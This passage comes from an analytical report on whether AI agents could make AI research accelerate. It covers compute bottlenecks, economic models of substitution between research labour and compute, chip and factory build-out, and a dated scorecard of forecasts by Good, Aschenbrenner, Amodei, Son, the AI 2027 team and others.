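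That is little compared with what a leading company's chips can do. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100 chips. Running at 40% of their stated speed, these chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in under two days. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, notes that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning as well as the first stage of training. A reply to that post points out that the figure covers only "most" of the year's models, so the largest ones may have used more.

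Kaplan also compared models' overall ability with their *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. The figures below come from *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report by IT之家. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. In these cases, companies gained more from what they did after pretraining than from a better pretrained model. But reinforcement learning also uses compute, so not all of the gain came from better methods.

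Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, separated two sources of software progress by training small models on every combination of data and model design from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together they made it 44 times as efficient in six years. That means efficiency doubled about every 13 months, which is close to the first doubling time in the table above. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-millionth of 10²⁶, so the ratio of data gains to design gains may be different for frontier models.

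Training data is a promising thing for agents to improve in the software loop, because they can filter text and write new examples. But some of the past gain from data came from collecting more of the web, and developers cannot keep repeating that.

Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. This is consistent with the small training runs because finding a better algorithm takes many experiments, most of which never lead to a released model. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, also describes compute as essential in IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, but expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs grow little.

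### Whether the software loop has started

Individual improvements by AI can be small. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent whose discoveries cut the training time of language models by 1%. Halving the training time would take 69 such improvements. The question is whether agents now find enough of them, or help people enough, to change the overall pace of progress.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct evidence. METR found that scores on Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It was confident that the speedup did not come from faster growth in training compute, and it attributed most of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI. Staff said that AI mainly assisted researchers and did little of the research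 on its own.

METR saw no bottleneck that seemed likely to stop progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how well it supports the conclusions.

Faster growth in training compute is not the only way that chips could explain the change. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips for experiments. Tadepalli uses a model from Ryan Greenblatt in which

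software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI doubles a company's effective research labour and the company doubles its research compute to match, progress is twice as fast. Doubling the labour alone would make it 46% faster. Tadepalli estimates that counting the extra compute reduces AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration from 80% to less than half.

OpenAI's explanation of its own progress is closer to Tadepalli's than to METR's. Its pretraining loss fell much faster in 2026, and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI attributes this mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation. Each company could be right about its own progress. But if the agents' help is fully effective only when research compute grows too, then the loop observed so far is running on a growing supply of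 chips.

A doubled pace of progress also doesn't show that λ exceeds β. When agents start to do research, the effective number of researchers jumps, and progress speeds up even if new ideas are quickly getting harder to find, though the pace would then slowly fall again. Self-reinforcing growth would keep accelerating after agents had taken over most of the work.

There is only just starting to be enough data to tell these possibilities apart. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* observes that the data from Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump when Mythos arrived, followed by growth at the old rate. Including unreleased models makes that reading much harder to defend. But the period since October 2025 is short, and Anthropic's agents still rely on people for much of the research.

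### Experiments need chips too

The simple software loop counts only researchers, but most ideas in AI need testing. If the chips can run 1,000 experiments a month, a millionfold increase in researchers will not produce a million times as many results. How far better-designed experiments can make up for missing chips depends on how easily research labour can replace compute, which economists usually describe with this formula:

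Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is the compute for experiments, L is research labour, and α is the weight on compute. Y, K and L all start at 1. The parameter ρ equals 1 − 1/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution used earlier for tasks. If ρ is below 0, labour and compute are complements, and a fixed amount of compute caps the pace of progress.

With equal weights (α = 0.5), fixed compute (K = 1) and ρ = −0.2, the formula becomes

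Y = [0.5 + 0.5 × L^(−0.2)]^(−5)

As L grows without limit, L^(−0.2) shrinks to zero and Y approaches 0.5^(−5), or 2⁵ = 32. Unlimited researchers would therefore make progress at most 32 times faster than today. The table gives the speed-up for other values of ρ.

| Research labour compared with today | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.1 | ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
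| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10 | 18 | 32 |
| 1 million times | 5.6 | 24 | 109 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | 1,024 | No limit |

The values barely differ at first, so a company whose agents have increased its research labour tenfold could not tell from the speed-up which column applies to it. At 1,000 times the labour, the pace already differs by a factor of three between −0.2 and 0.

Even with a limit of 32, a year of today's progress could take as little as 11 days. But progress could not keep accelerating, because extra researchers would eventually stop raising the pace while new ideas kept getting harder to find. Once that happened, each doubling of software quality would take 41% longer than the last if β were 0.5.

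Whitfill and Wu prove a general version of this result. When labour and compute are complements and the supply of chips is fixed, growth explodes only if ideas get *easier* to find as software improves. They consider that implausible, because a fixed team of human researchers could then have caused an explosion without AI. If labour and compute are substitutes, the condition for an explosion is that λ exceeds β, as in the simple loop.

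### What AI companies' choices suggest

To find out which case applies, Whitfill and Wu studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between people and compute, using 27 yearly observations from 2014 to 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If a company responds by greatly increasing its compute per employee, the two are probably easy to substitute for each other. If it keeps roughly the same mix, it probably needs both.

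The first estimate treats all research compute alike and puts the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour (σ) at 2.58. At that value the two would be strong substitutes, so an explosion would be possible even with a fixed supply of chips.

Their second estimate counts experiments near the size of a frontier model, because an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one. By this measure, research became more expensive. For example, if computation gets ten times cheaper while frontier training runs become 100 times larger, an experiment at 1% of frontier size costs ten times as much as before. The second estimate is σ = −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no sense in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra frontier experiments.

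The same 27 observations therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on what researchers have to test. The data are also weak. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. They based this ratio on one report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. They also estimated some wages from job advertisements, and their headcounts mix researchers with other staff.

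The fixed ratio is a particular problem for the second estimate because it assumes a constant number of frontier experiments, which is one of the two inputs whose relationship the estimate is meant to measure. The second model explains 98% of the variation, but this close fit is therefore much weaker evidence than it seems. The first estimate has better data but leaves out the growth in the size of experiments. A company's actual records of research compute would be more useful than further analysis of these 27 observations.

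### Davidson's case for a weaker limit

Economists' estimates of ρ for labour and capital in other parts of the economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15. By the formula, those values would limit the speed-up of AI research to between about two and 100 times. For American manufacturing, the estimate is about −0.4, which gives a limit of about six times. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, argues that these figures are a poor guide to AI research.

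One reason is that the studies usually observe the ratio of labour to capital changing by about a factor of two, while a software explosion would raise research labour by factors of thousands or millions. The studies also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. In a survey that Davidson cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be about six times faster if all of a company's researchers were as good as its best one. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but they support the idea that better researchers get more out of the same chips.

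Time to reorganise also matters. A factory that suddenly doubles its workforce may have nowhere to put the new workers, but over several years it can change its methods to use them. Estimates over longer periods tend to show weaker bottlenecks. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks. They could stop failing experiments early, learn from smaller models, or work on scaffolds and data, which may need fewer large experiments. Only one of these approaches would have to work for progress to continue.

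Better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If training becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Effective research compute then grows without more chips, so the formula's assumption that K is fixed no longer holds.

One objection is that researchers care about experiments near the frontier, and better algorithms move the frontier too. They make a company's experiments and its largest training runs more efficient by the same proportion, so the company can run no more near-frontier experiments than before. Davidson replies that researchers may be able to predict how a method will work in a large model from ever smaller tests. Davidson also notes that algorithms have kept improving over the past ten years, even though the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of chips and the world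 can therefore run fewer near-frontier experiments.

The historical reply is less decisive than it seems. The number of AI researchers and total research compute both grew enormously over those ten years, and this growth could have hidden the effect of having fewer near-frontier experiments. The history does rule out the extreme case in which only such experiments matter.

Davidson's estimate that ρ probably lies between −0.2 and 0 depends heavily on intuition. He considered what unlimited researchers could do, discussed it with people in the field, and found a maximum speed-up below about 30 hard to believe. He concedes that a sceptic could accept a low maximum. Neither side can test its intuition yet, because nobody has observed a company with 1,000 times as much research labour on the same chips.

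Despite these arguments, Davidson gives only a 10% to 40% chance that software improvements will multiply effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. *Effective compute* counts both the chips and the efficiency of the software that uses them.

### Better chip designs

Agents that design chips can loosen the limits on both experiments and copies. Their work takes longer to have an effect because a factory has to make the chip. Processing an advanced wafer alone takes several months, and a design error found in a prototype can require another production run.

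Suppose a new chip takes 30 months from the first plans to large shipments, 15 for design and 15 for prototypes, testing and starting production. If agents cut design to one month, the chip arrives after 16 months. Cutting design to one day would save only about another month. Agents could run much better simulations, which might make one prototype unnecessary, but they cannot make the factory's chemical and optical processes run at the speed of software.

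Better chip designs reach users quickly once production starts, because the stock of chips is growing fast. If total computing power grows 3.3-fold in a year, chips added that year provide about 70% of it by the end of the year, even if nobody retires an old one.

Chips' performance per dollar has been improving by about 49% a year, which doubles it every 21 months. If agents made chips improve twice as fast, it would double about every ten and a half months. That would be a major change in hardware, but still slow compared with the later doublings in the accelerating software case. Recent gains from faster memory suggest that agents might do better by designing chips specifically to run more agents, but those chips would still need scarce memory and packaging.

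### Factories, power and machines

Building more chips is the slowest way to expand compute, but it can go further than making software more efficient before it reaches a limit. It requires chip factories and their equipment, data centres, and electricity.

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI processors, began building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024. Factories in Taiwan usually take closer to two years. The lithography machines that print the circuits come from a single company, ASML in the Netherlands. ASML and its suppliers would first have to expand before many factories could be built at once.

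Power supply can take even longer to expand. A data centre often takes one to two years to build and a gas power station two to three, not counting any wait for the turbines. High-voltage lines can take five to ten years in the United States and Europe, largely because of permits. The two newest nuclear reactors in the US state of Georgia each took about ten years to build. Companies can avoid some of these delays by installing solar panels, batteries and generators on site, but factories also have to make that equipment.

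These delays limit growth even when the investment is extremely profitable. Suppose each complete production site, including its share of power and machines, earns enough to start i new sites a year, and each new site takes D years to build. If no site wears out, the number of sites grows at a steady rate g that satisfies

g = i · e^(−gD)

If each site could pay for one more site every year and building took no time, the number of sites would double about every eight months. If construction took three years, the number would double every 24 months. Doubling each site's earnings or halving the construction time would shorten that to about 17 months, so agents help as much by speeding up construction as by making more money, at least in this range.

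Agents could soon speed up design work, planning and permit applications. Pouring concrete and installing machines faster would need robots or more workers. Governments may also choose not to shorten public consultations and safety reviews, even if an agent can prepare the documents in an hour.

The economic case for this loop is less speculative than the case for automating research alone. Trammell and Korinek review models of an economy in which machines can do essentially all work. They find that automating production would be enough to raise growth dramatically, because machines could then make more machines. Automating research would speed up that rise in growth but might not be enough to cause it. The result for production assumes full automation, however, and today's agents do almost none of the physical work.

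### How the loops reinforce each other

Software research, chip design and investment may together keep growth accelerating even if each is too weak to do so alone. As a simplified example, suppose that doubling the amount of research eventually produces 0.8 doublings of software quality. This number is λ/β in the earlier notation, and because it is below 1, the software loop slows down when it runs on its own.

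Now suppose that the same doubling of research also leads to 0.15 doublings in the quality of chips, and that the extra income pays for another 0.1 doublings in their number. Both let the company run more research agents. One doubling of research then leads to 1.05 further doublings (0.8 + 0.15 + 0.1), and growth accelerates because the total is above one. If income paid for no extra chips, the total would be 0.95 and growth would slow.

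Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) develop a much fuller model on this principle in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*. Progress in one research sector can speed up research in others (the technological feedback loop), and higher output funds more research in all of them (the economic feedback loop). Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together overcome the diminishing returns to ideas.

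In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity (growth without limit in finite time) within six years. Fully automating software research is a very demanding condition. Bottlenecks do not change the result if agents take over further tasks fast enough, so the forecast also depends on agents learning new kinds of work.

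The result makes it less important whether software alone can produce explosive growth. Someone who thinks ρ is −0.4 can still expect explosive growth from all the loops together, because the supply of compute would no longer be fixed. However, that growth would arrive more slowly. In the example above, the software loop cannot sustain its own acceleration, so further acceleration depends on better chips and new factories, which take time to develop and build.

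Epoch AI's GATE model centres on the investment loop. Investment in chips and research raises effective compute, which lets AI do a larger share of the economy's tasks. Output rises, and people divide it between consumption and further investment, including in more compute. The equation from Erdil and Besiroglu near the start has a similar loop, but assumes that a digital worker can already do any job.

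In GATE, expanding investment very quickly also costs more per unit, just as a company would pay more if it tried to hire every builder of chip factories in the same year. Investors in the model still have a reason to begin before agents earn much, because they expect the capacity they build now to be valuable when AI can do more tasks, and investors in the real compute build-out are making a similar bet.

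## What forecasters have predicted, and how the predictions stand

Since the 1940s, people have predicted machines that multiply themselves. The earliest writers worked out how this could happen but said little about when. More recent forecasters give dates and numbers of agents, and enough of those dates have passed to compare some forecasts with what happened.

### Machines that make machines

In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could build a copy of itself. His design has a constructor, a copier, a controller and a written description of the whole machine. The constructor builds whatever the description specifies. The copier then duplicates the description, and the controller puts the duplicate into the new machine, which can repeat the process. If the description includes some other device, every generation builds that device too. Von Neumann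 thought that machines below a certain level of complexity could build only simpler machines, while those above it could build machines at least as complex as themselves.

Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine is an early version of premise 1, that an agent can build a working agent. The machine copies its own description and builds a new machine from it, using parts from a reservoir that von Neumann assumed was available. An AI agent can copy its description (its weights and instructions) almost instantly, but it can't build the chips it runs on.

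In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. He called this an "intelligence explosion". It depends on premise 6, that the agents' work improves the technology, and it requires better designs rather than more hardware. The dates predicted for such a machine have passed. Good thought one would probably exist before 2000, and in 1993 the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge predicted one within thirty years, according to Telling the Future's *Is This the Singularity?*.

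Starting in the 1990s, the economist Robin Hanson studied an economy in which companies can copy human minds as software. If a copy costs only the hardware it runs on, employers keep making copies until wages fall to the cost of that hardware, much as competition would drive down the price of an invoicing agent. Hanson's argument depends mainly on premise 3, that an agent's work is worth more than it costs. The scarce input in his economy is hardware.

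Hanson also divided economic history into periods of exponential growth. Situational Awareness' *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, lists the world economy's doubling time in each of his periods: 230,000 years under hunting, 860 under farming, 58 under early science and commerce, and 15 under industry. Each change of period cut the doubling time by a factor of about 4 to 270. Another cut in that range would reduce the 15 years to somewhere between three weeks and almost four years, so the pattern is of very little use for predicting how fast the economy would grow in the next period.

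In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed "Comprehensive AI Services", the closest earlier idea to agents that build specialised agents. He expected AI to develop as a large collection of services, each with a limited job, including some that develop new services. If asked to translate a rare language, for example, the system would gather text, train a translator, test it and put it to use. No single machine would have to improve itself or pursue goals of its own.

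Drexler's proposal relies on premises 1 and 5, since the services must work and eventually cover most jobs. He argued that a machine performing about 10¹⁵ operations a second might exceed the basic capacity of a human brain. One H100 chip does roughly that, so on this view running the services would take little computing power and developing them would be the hard part. An important difference from his picture is that agents in 2026 usually build a specialist by writing new instructions for a general model instead of training a separate one.

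### How many agents

Aschenbrenner predicted that by about 2027 the available chips could run perhaps 100 million "human-researcher-equivalents", and could soon run them at ten times human speed or more. His prediction depends most on premise 6, because he argues that agents only have to automate AI research at first and can automate other jobs later.

Aschenbrenner's forecast assumes that a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, so an agent that writes 35 tokens a second counts as 21 people. By that measure, and using Epoch AI's output figures for Kimi K2.6, the Nvidia Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could already run the equivalent of 300 million to 12 billion people. Hardware capacity passed the forecast early, but the automated researchers he described still don't exist. Kimi K2.6 may need less compute than a model that could do their work, but capacity exceeds the forecast by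 enough to suggest that the number of copies was never the main obstacle.

Situational Awareness does treat a different compute limit, the supply of chips for experiments, as the main obstacle. Aschenbrenner expects a millionfold increase in research effort to speed up progress only about tenfold. He argues that researchers who check their code thoroughly could cut the compute needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten, and that agents could also learn to predict results from small tests.

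Aschenbrenner credits his friend James Bradbury with the best counterargument he has heard. Tens of thousands of academics work on machine learning but contribute little to frontier models, which suggests that researchers without chips don't achieve much. Aschenbrenner replies that most academics work on other problems and don't know the methods that companies keep secret. He adds that Google DeepMind reportedly had far more compute for experiments than OpenAI but didn't progress much faster. This last point is weak because it relies on a rumour and compares only two companies.

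He also gave a slower timetable in case some parts of research proved hard to automate. On this timetable, agents would speed up work by 1.5 to 2 times in 2026–27 and by more than 3 times in 2027–28, and progress would be at least ten times faster in 2028–29. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress is now 1.9 times as fast fits the range for 2026–27, although extra compute may explain part of the speedup. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, from about the middle of 2026, left the prediction of AGI by 2027 open. He had claimed that secret algorithms would give American companies a lasting lead, which the scorecard marked as wrong because Chinese models were only three to six months behind.

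In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of a model more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and working at 10 to 100 times human speed. Like Karnofsky, he estimated the number of copies by assuming that the chips used to train the model would then run it. Compute sets the number of copies, but Amodei expected experiments, missing data and human institutions to limit what they could achieve, so premise 5 is the difficult one. He thought the "country" could arrive as early as 2026. By February 2026 he was 90% confident of seeing it within ten years, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*.

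Masayoshi Son, the head of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, made the largest near-term forecast of agent numbers. In July 2025 he suggested that SoftBank could have a billion agents working alongside its employees by the end of that year, according to Digital Trends' *SoftBank developing AI agents to make each worker like a ‘thousand-armed deity’*. He estimated that replacing one employee would take about 1,000 agents, according to heise's *Softbank*. He also expected agents to make more agents, and IEEE ComSoc's *Softbank developing autonomous AI agents* quotes him saying that they would "self-evolve and self-replicate" to carry out subtasks.

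Son's forecast depends on premise 3, and the price it assumes is hard to believe. He expected each agent to be active around the clock for 40 yen a month, about 27 US cents. At $10 per million tokens, that buys 27,000 tokens a month, or 13 minutes of continuous writing. All the AI chips in the world at the end of 2025 could have kept at most about 400 million agents writing at once on a model like Kimi K2.6, with contexts of 25,000 tokens. A billion agents would have been possible only if most were idle or ran on much smaller models.

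SoftBank Group's *Annual Report FY2025* gives a vaguer aim for the end of 2025, which is to launch "one of the world's largest AI agents" across the company. Son has since predicted 100 trillion agents by 2040, without offering a model behind the number, according to The Next Web's *Masayoshi Son says AI will cost $5tn a year by 2040*. Reaching that number from a billion in 2025 would take growth of about 2.2-fold a year, which is slower than inference capacity is growing now but would be hard to sustain for 15 years.

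The compute forecast for the *AI 2027* scenario explains its calculations in much more detail. *AI 2027* expects the leading company to run a million copies at 50 times human speed, equal to 50 million people, on only 6% of its compute at the end of 2027. A table in the same forecast has 600,000 copies each writing 430 tokens a second. If a person thinks at ten words a second, as the summary implies, those copies equal about 19 million people. Under Aschenbrenner's assumption about human thinking speed, they would equal about 155 million. Any estimate of "human equivalents" should therefore be given with its conversion rate.

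The company in the scenario uses no more than 6% of its compute to run AI researchers, because additional researchers would have too few experiments to run. By late 2027 it uses 35% of its compute for experiments. The forecast depends on premise 6, with agents speeding up progress 4-fold in early 2027 and 2,000-fold by the end of the year.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described how AI agents might take over coding and then AI research during 2027. The team considered 2027 the single most likely year. Their medians (the dates they thought equally likely to prove too early or too late) were somewhat later, although critics often treat 2027 as their central estimate. Members of the team have since revised their dates several times.

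| When | What the team expected |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI most likely in 2027, with later medians |
| Around January 2026 | Fully autonomous coding in the early 2030s, superintelligence in 2034 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder by mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) or mid-2030 (Lifland) |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier than in April |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 |

The rows are for different milestones, so they can't be read as a single series. An "automated coder" exists when a company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. A "superhuman AI researcher" exists when a company would rather lay off all its human researchers than stop using AI.

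HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* reported that the later dates in January came after a year in which progress seemed slower than the scenario had predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised this estimate to about 75% in July. A milestone predicted for 24 months after the scenario's publication would take about 37 months at 65% of the predicted pace and 32 months at 75%.

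*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought forward Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 and Lifland's from early 2032, mainly because METR's time horizons were doubling about every four months instead of the five and a half the forecasters had assumed. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed the dates little but added two methods, based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up their engineers.

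METR's report on Anthropic caused a much larger revision. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone now makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, five months earlier than in the scenario. Less than three months before, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one, had put the chance of this happening by November below 4%. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They also put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

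Lifland and colleagues' simpler methods give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Their full model gives February 2027 when restricted to runs that match METR's estimate. The agreement among these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the methods use the same recent data from Anthropic. The February 2027 date also relies on a model that had just given a very low probability to what happened. They tried to find out why the model had gone wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

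One of the methods extrapolates from the speed-ups that Anthropic's staff report. Users of the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. Under Greenblatt's formula for software progress, 12 times the research labour with no extra compute would make progress almost four times as fast. METR measured about half that. Either the staff overestimate their gains or too few of them use the best model, and in both cases a forecast based on their reports would give too early a date.

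Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that dates should move earlier but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worries that some people now treat a possibility as the default. According to Patel's summary in Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano, an AI safety researcher, sees about a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow a government will arrive within a year.

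The technology writer Ramez Naam disputes the measurements themselves. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he compares the forecasts with OpenAI's and Google's records of real work. The length of task that OpenAI's agents could handle with 80% reliability grew far more slowly between June and October than the scenario or METR's trend suggests. Records of real work are better evidence than benchmarks for whether agents can replace staff, though four months is a short period. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, Naam had also argued in September that progress showed no sign of speeding up. METR's report has since weakened that argument considerably.

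### Other dated forecasts

Clark estimates at least a 60% chance that AI will be able to build its own successor without people by the end of 2028. He didn't expect this in 2026, but thought a model smaller than the frontier models might do it within a year or two. In the nearest case so far, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller model, but post-training is only one stage of building a model.

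His forecast relies on premises 1 and 6, since he thinks AI research needs patient engineering more than radical new ideas. His evidence includes a test in which Anthropic's models speed up the training code for a small language model. The speed-up rose from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026, and a person would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Compute matters in his account mainly because frontier models cost so much to train, so he expects smaller models to come first. Clark also cites forecaster Ajeya Cotra's suggestion that agents might handle tasks of about 100 hours by the end of 2026. METR will struggle to check this, since none of its tasks is longer than 30 hours.

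OpenAI aimed to build an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It announced in September that it had met the first goal. Its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, so whether that claim is fair depends on what an intern has to do. Altman called the 2028 target an internal goal and said that the company might "totally fail" to reach it. Both goals depend on premises 4 and 6, because automated researchers help only if their work adds to what people already do. OpenAI is investing mainly in compute to reach them.

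Amodei's shorter-term forecasts are about software. In March 2025 he predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. He later said that this had happened at Anthropic but not everywhere, and Mowshowitz counts the prediction as wrong. In January 2026 he told the World Economic Forum in Davos that AI was six to twelve months from doing most software engineering from start to finish, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). The end of that range is one month away, and OpenAI's agents still fail three quarters of the tasks that involve writing code for running models, so the forecast looks likely to be wrong for at least that kind of work.

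Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers and executives on his podcast, has shortened his forecasts. He once gave a 60% chance of AGI by 2040, according to the Limitless Podcast. In October 2026 he expected systems that match people at all mental work and "vastly outnumber humanity" within a couple of years, according to HotAir's *How Soon Will AI Dramatically Change the Economy?* (2026). On 13 November he said that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was a couple of years away and "possibly only a couple of months", as quoted by Buntz in *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement*. The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap* gives 2030 as his date for AI that matches the best experts in every field.

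The main reason was mathematics, where models went from unreliable addition to solving a Millennium Prize problem in about three years. Patel argues, according to Noahpinion, that AI research is similar because great persistence can find many improvements people have missed. This argument for premises 4 and 6 fits the parts of AI research that have a clear score, such as making code faster. But testing ideas about large models costs far more than checking proofs, so compute could slow AI research in a way it did not slow mathematics.

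Ege Erdil, Besiroglu's co-author on the growth model, expects a longer wait. In a 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he thought AI would need about another 30 years to do everything a remote worker can. Besiroglu was only slightly more optimistic. In a debate that Patel hosted in November 2026, Erdil's median for full automation was 2040, and he gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029. The two milestones are not identical, but his estimate has also moved earlier.

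Erdil's doubts are more about premise 5 than about compute. *Summary of Epoch’s AI timelines podcast*, which is unofficial, attributes his caution to slow progress in agency, common sense and physical tasks. On the podcast, he expected US growth above 5% a year around 2055 to 2060, while Matthew Barnett, another Epoch AI researcher, expected it around 2035 to 2040.

### Forecasts that were too cautious

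Over the past two years, missed predictions about AI have underestimated progress more often than they have overestimated it, despite their reputation for being too optimistic. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts from experts, the public and "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting world events. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI company leaders were usually too optimistic, but only slightly.

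The forecasts were furthest off on mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 published AI researchers was that AI would solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. OpenAI's agents proved the Navier–Stokes result in September 2026. Todd had given a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027. He had also predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September.

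Revenue also grew faster than expected. Superforecasters predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would together earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Even *AI 2027* was too low. It predicted $38 billion for the largest company in September, compared with about $65 billion at Anthropic. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for the industry by the end of the year may be too high. He and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would have little visible effect on GDP or employment by now.

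Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up AI research by 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz, well below the 1.7 times that Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's report. How far off he was depends on how much of Anthropic's acceleration comes from AI. If Tadepalli is right that AI accounts for less than half of it, the speed-up from AI is below 1.45 times, and his forecast could have been close.

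### The record in December 2026

| Forecaster and date | Prediction | Due | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | A machine that surpasses people at all intellectual work | 2000 | Wrong |
| Vinge, 1993 | Superhuman intelligence | 2023 | Wrong |
| AI researchers, 2024 | AI solves a major open maths problem | About 2054 | Too cautious: solved in 2026 |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | True at Anthropic, wrong overall |
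| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Largest AI company earns $38 billion a year | September 2026 | Too cautious: about $65 billion |
| Son, July 2025 | A billion agents at SoftBank | End of 2025 | Unconfirmed |
| Todd, August 2025 | 32% on FrontierMath | End of 2026 | Too cautious: 94% by September |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Automated research intern | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own definition |
| Amodei, January 2026 | AI does most software engineering from start to finish | January 2027 | Not yet due |
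| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | AI does the work of an AI researcher | End of 2027 | Not yet due |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | A million copies at 50 times human speed in one company | End of 2027 | Not yet due |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2027 | Not yet due |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Not yet due |
| Clark, 2026 | AI builds its successor without people (60% or more) | End of 2028 | Not yet due |
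| Patel, November 2026 | AI matches the best experts in every field | 2030 | Not yet due |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation (median) | 2040 | Not yet due |
| Son, 2026 | 100 trillion agents | 2040 | Not yet due |

Most of the important forecasts about exponential automation are still open. The settled ones mostly concern test scores, revenue and single achievements, so a good record on them does not show that someone can predict when agents will replace researchers. Forecasts given as probabilities are also hard to score one at a time. Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI will have built its successor by 2029, so if none has, that alone won't show the estimate was wrong. Lifland and colleagues assume there will be no deliberate slowdown, so their forecast would go untested if one happened.

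### How much of the disagreement is about compute

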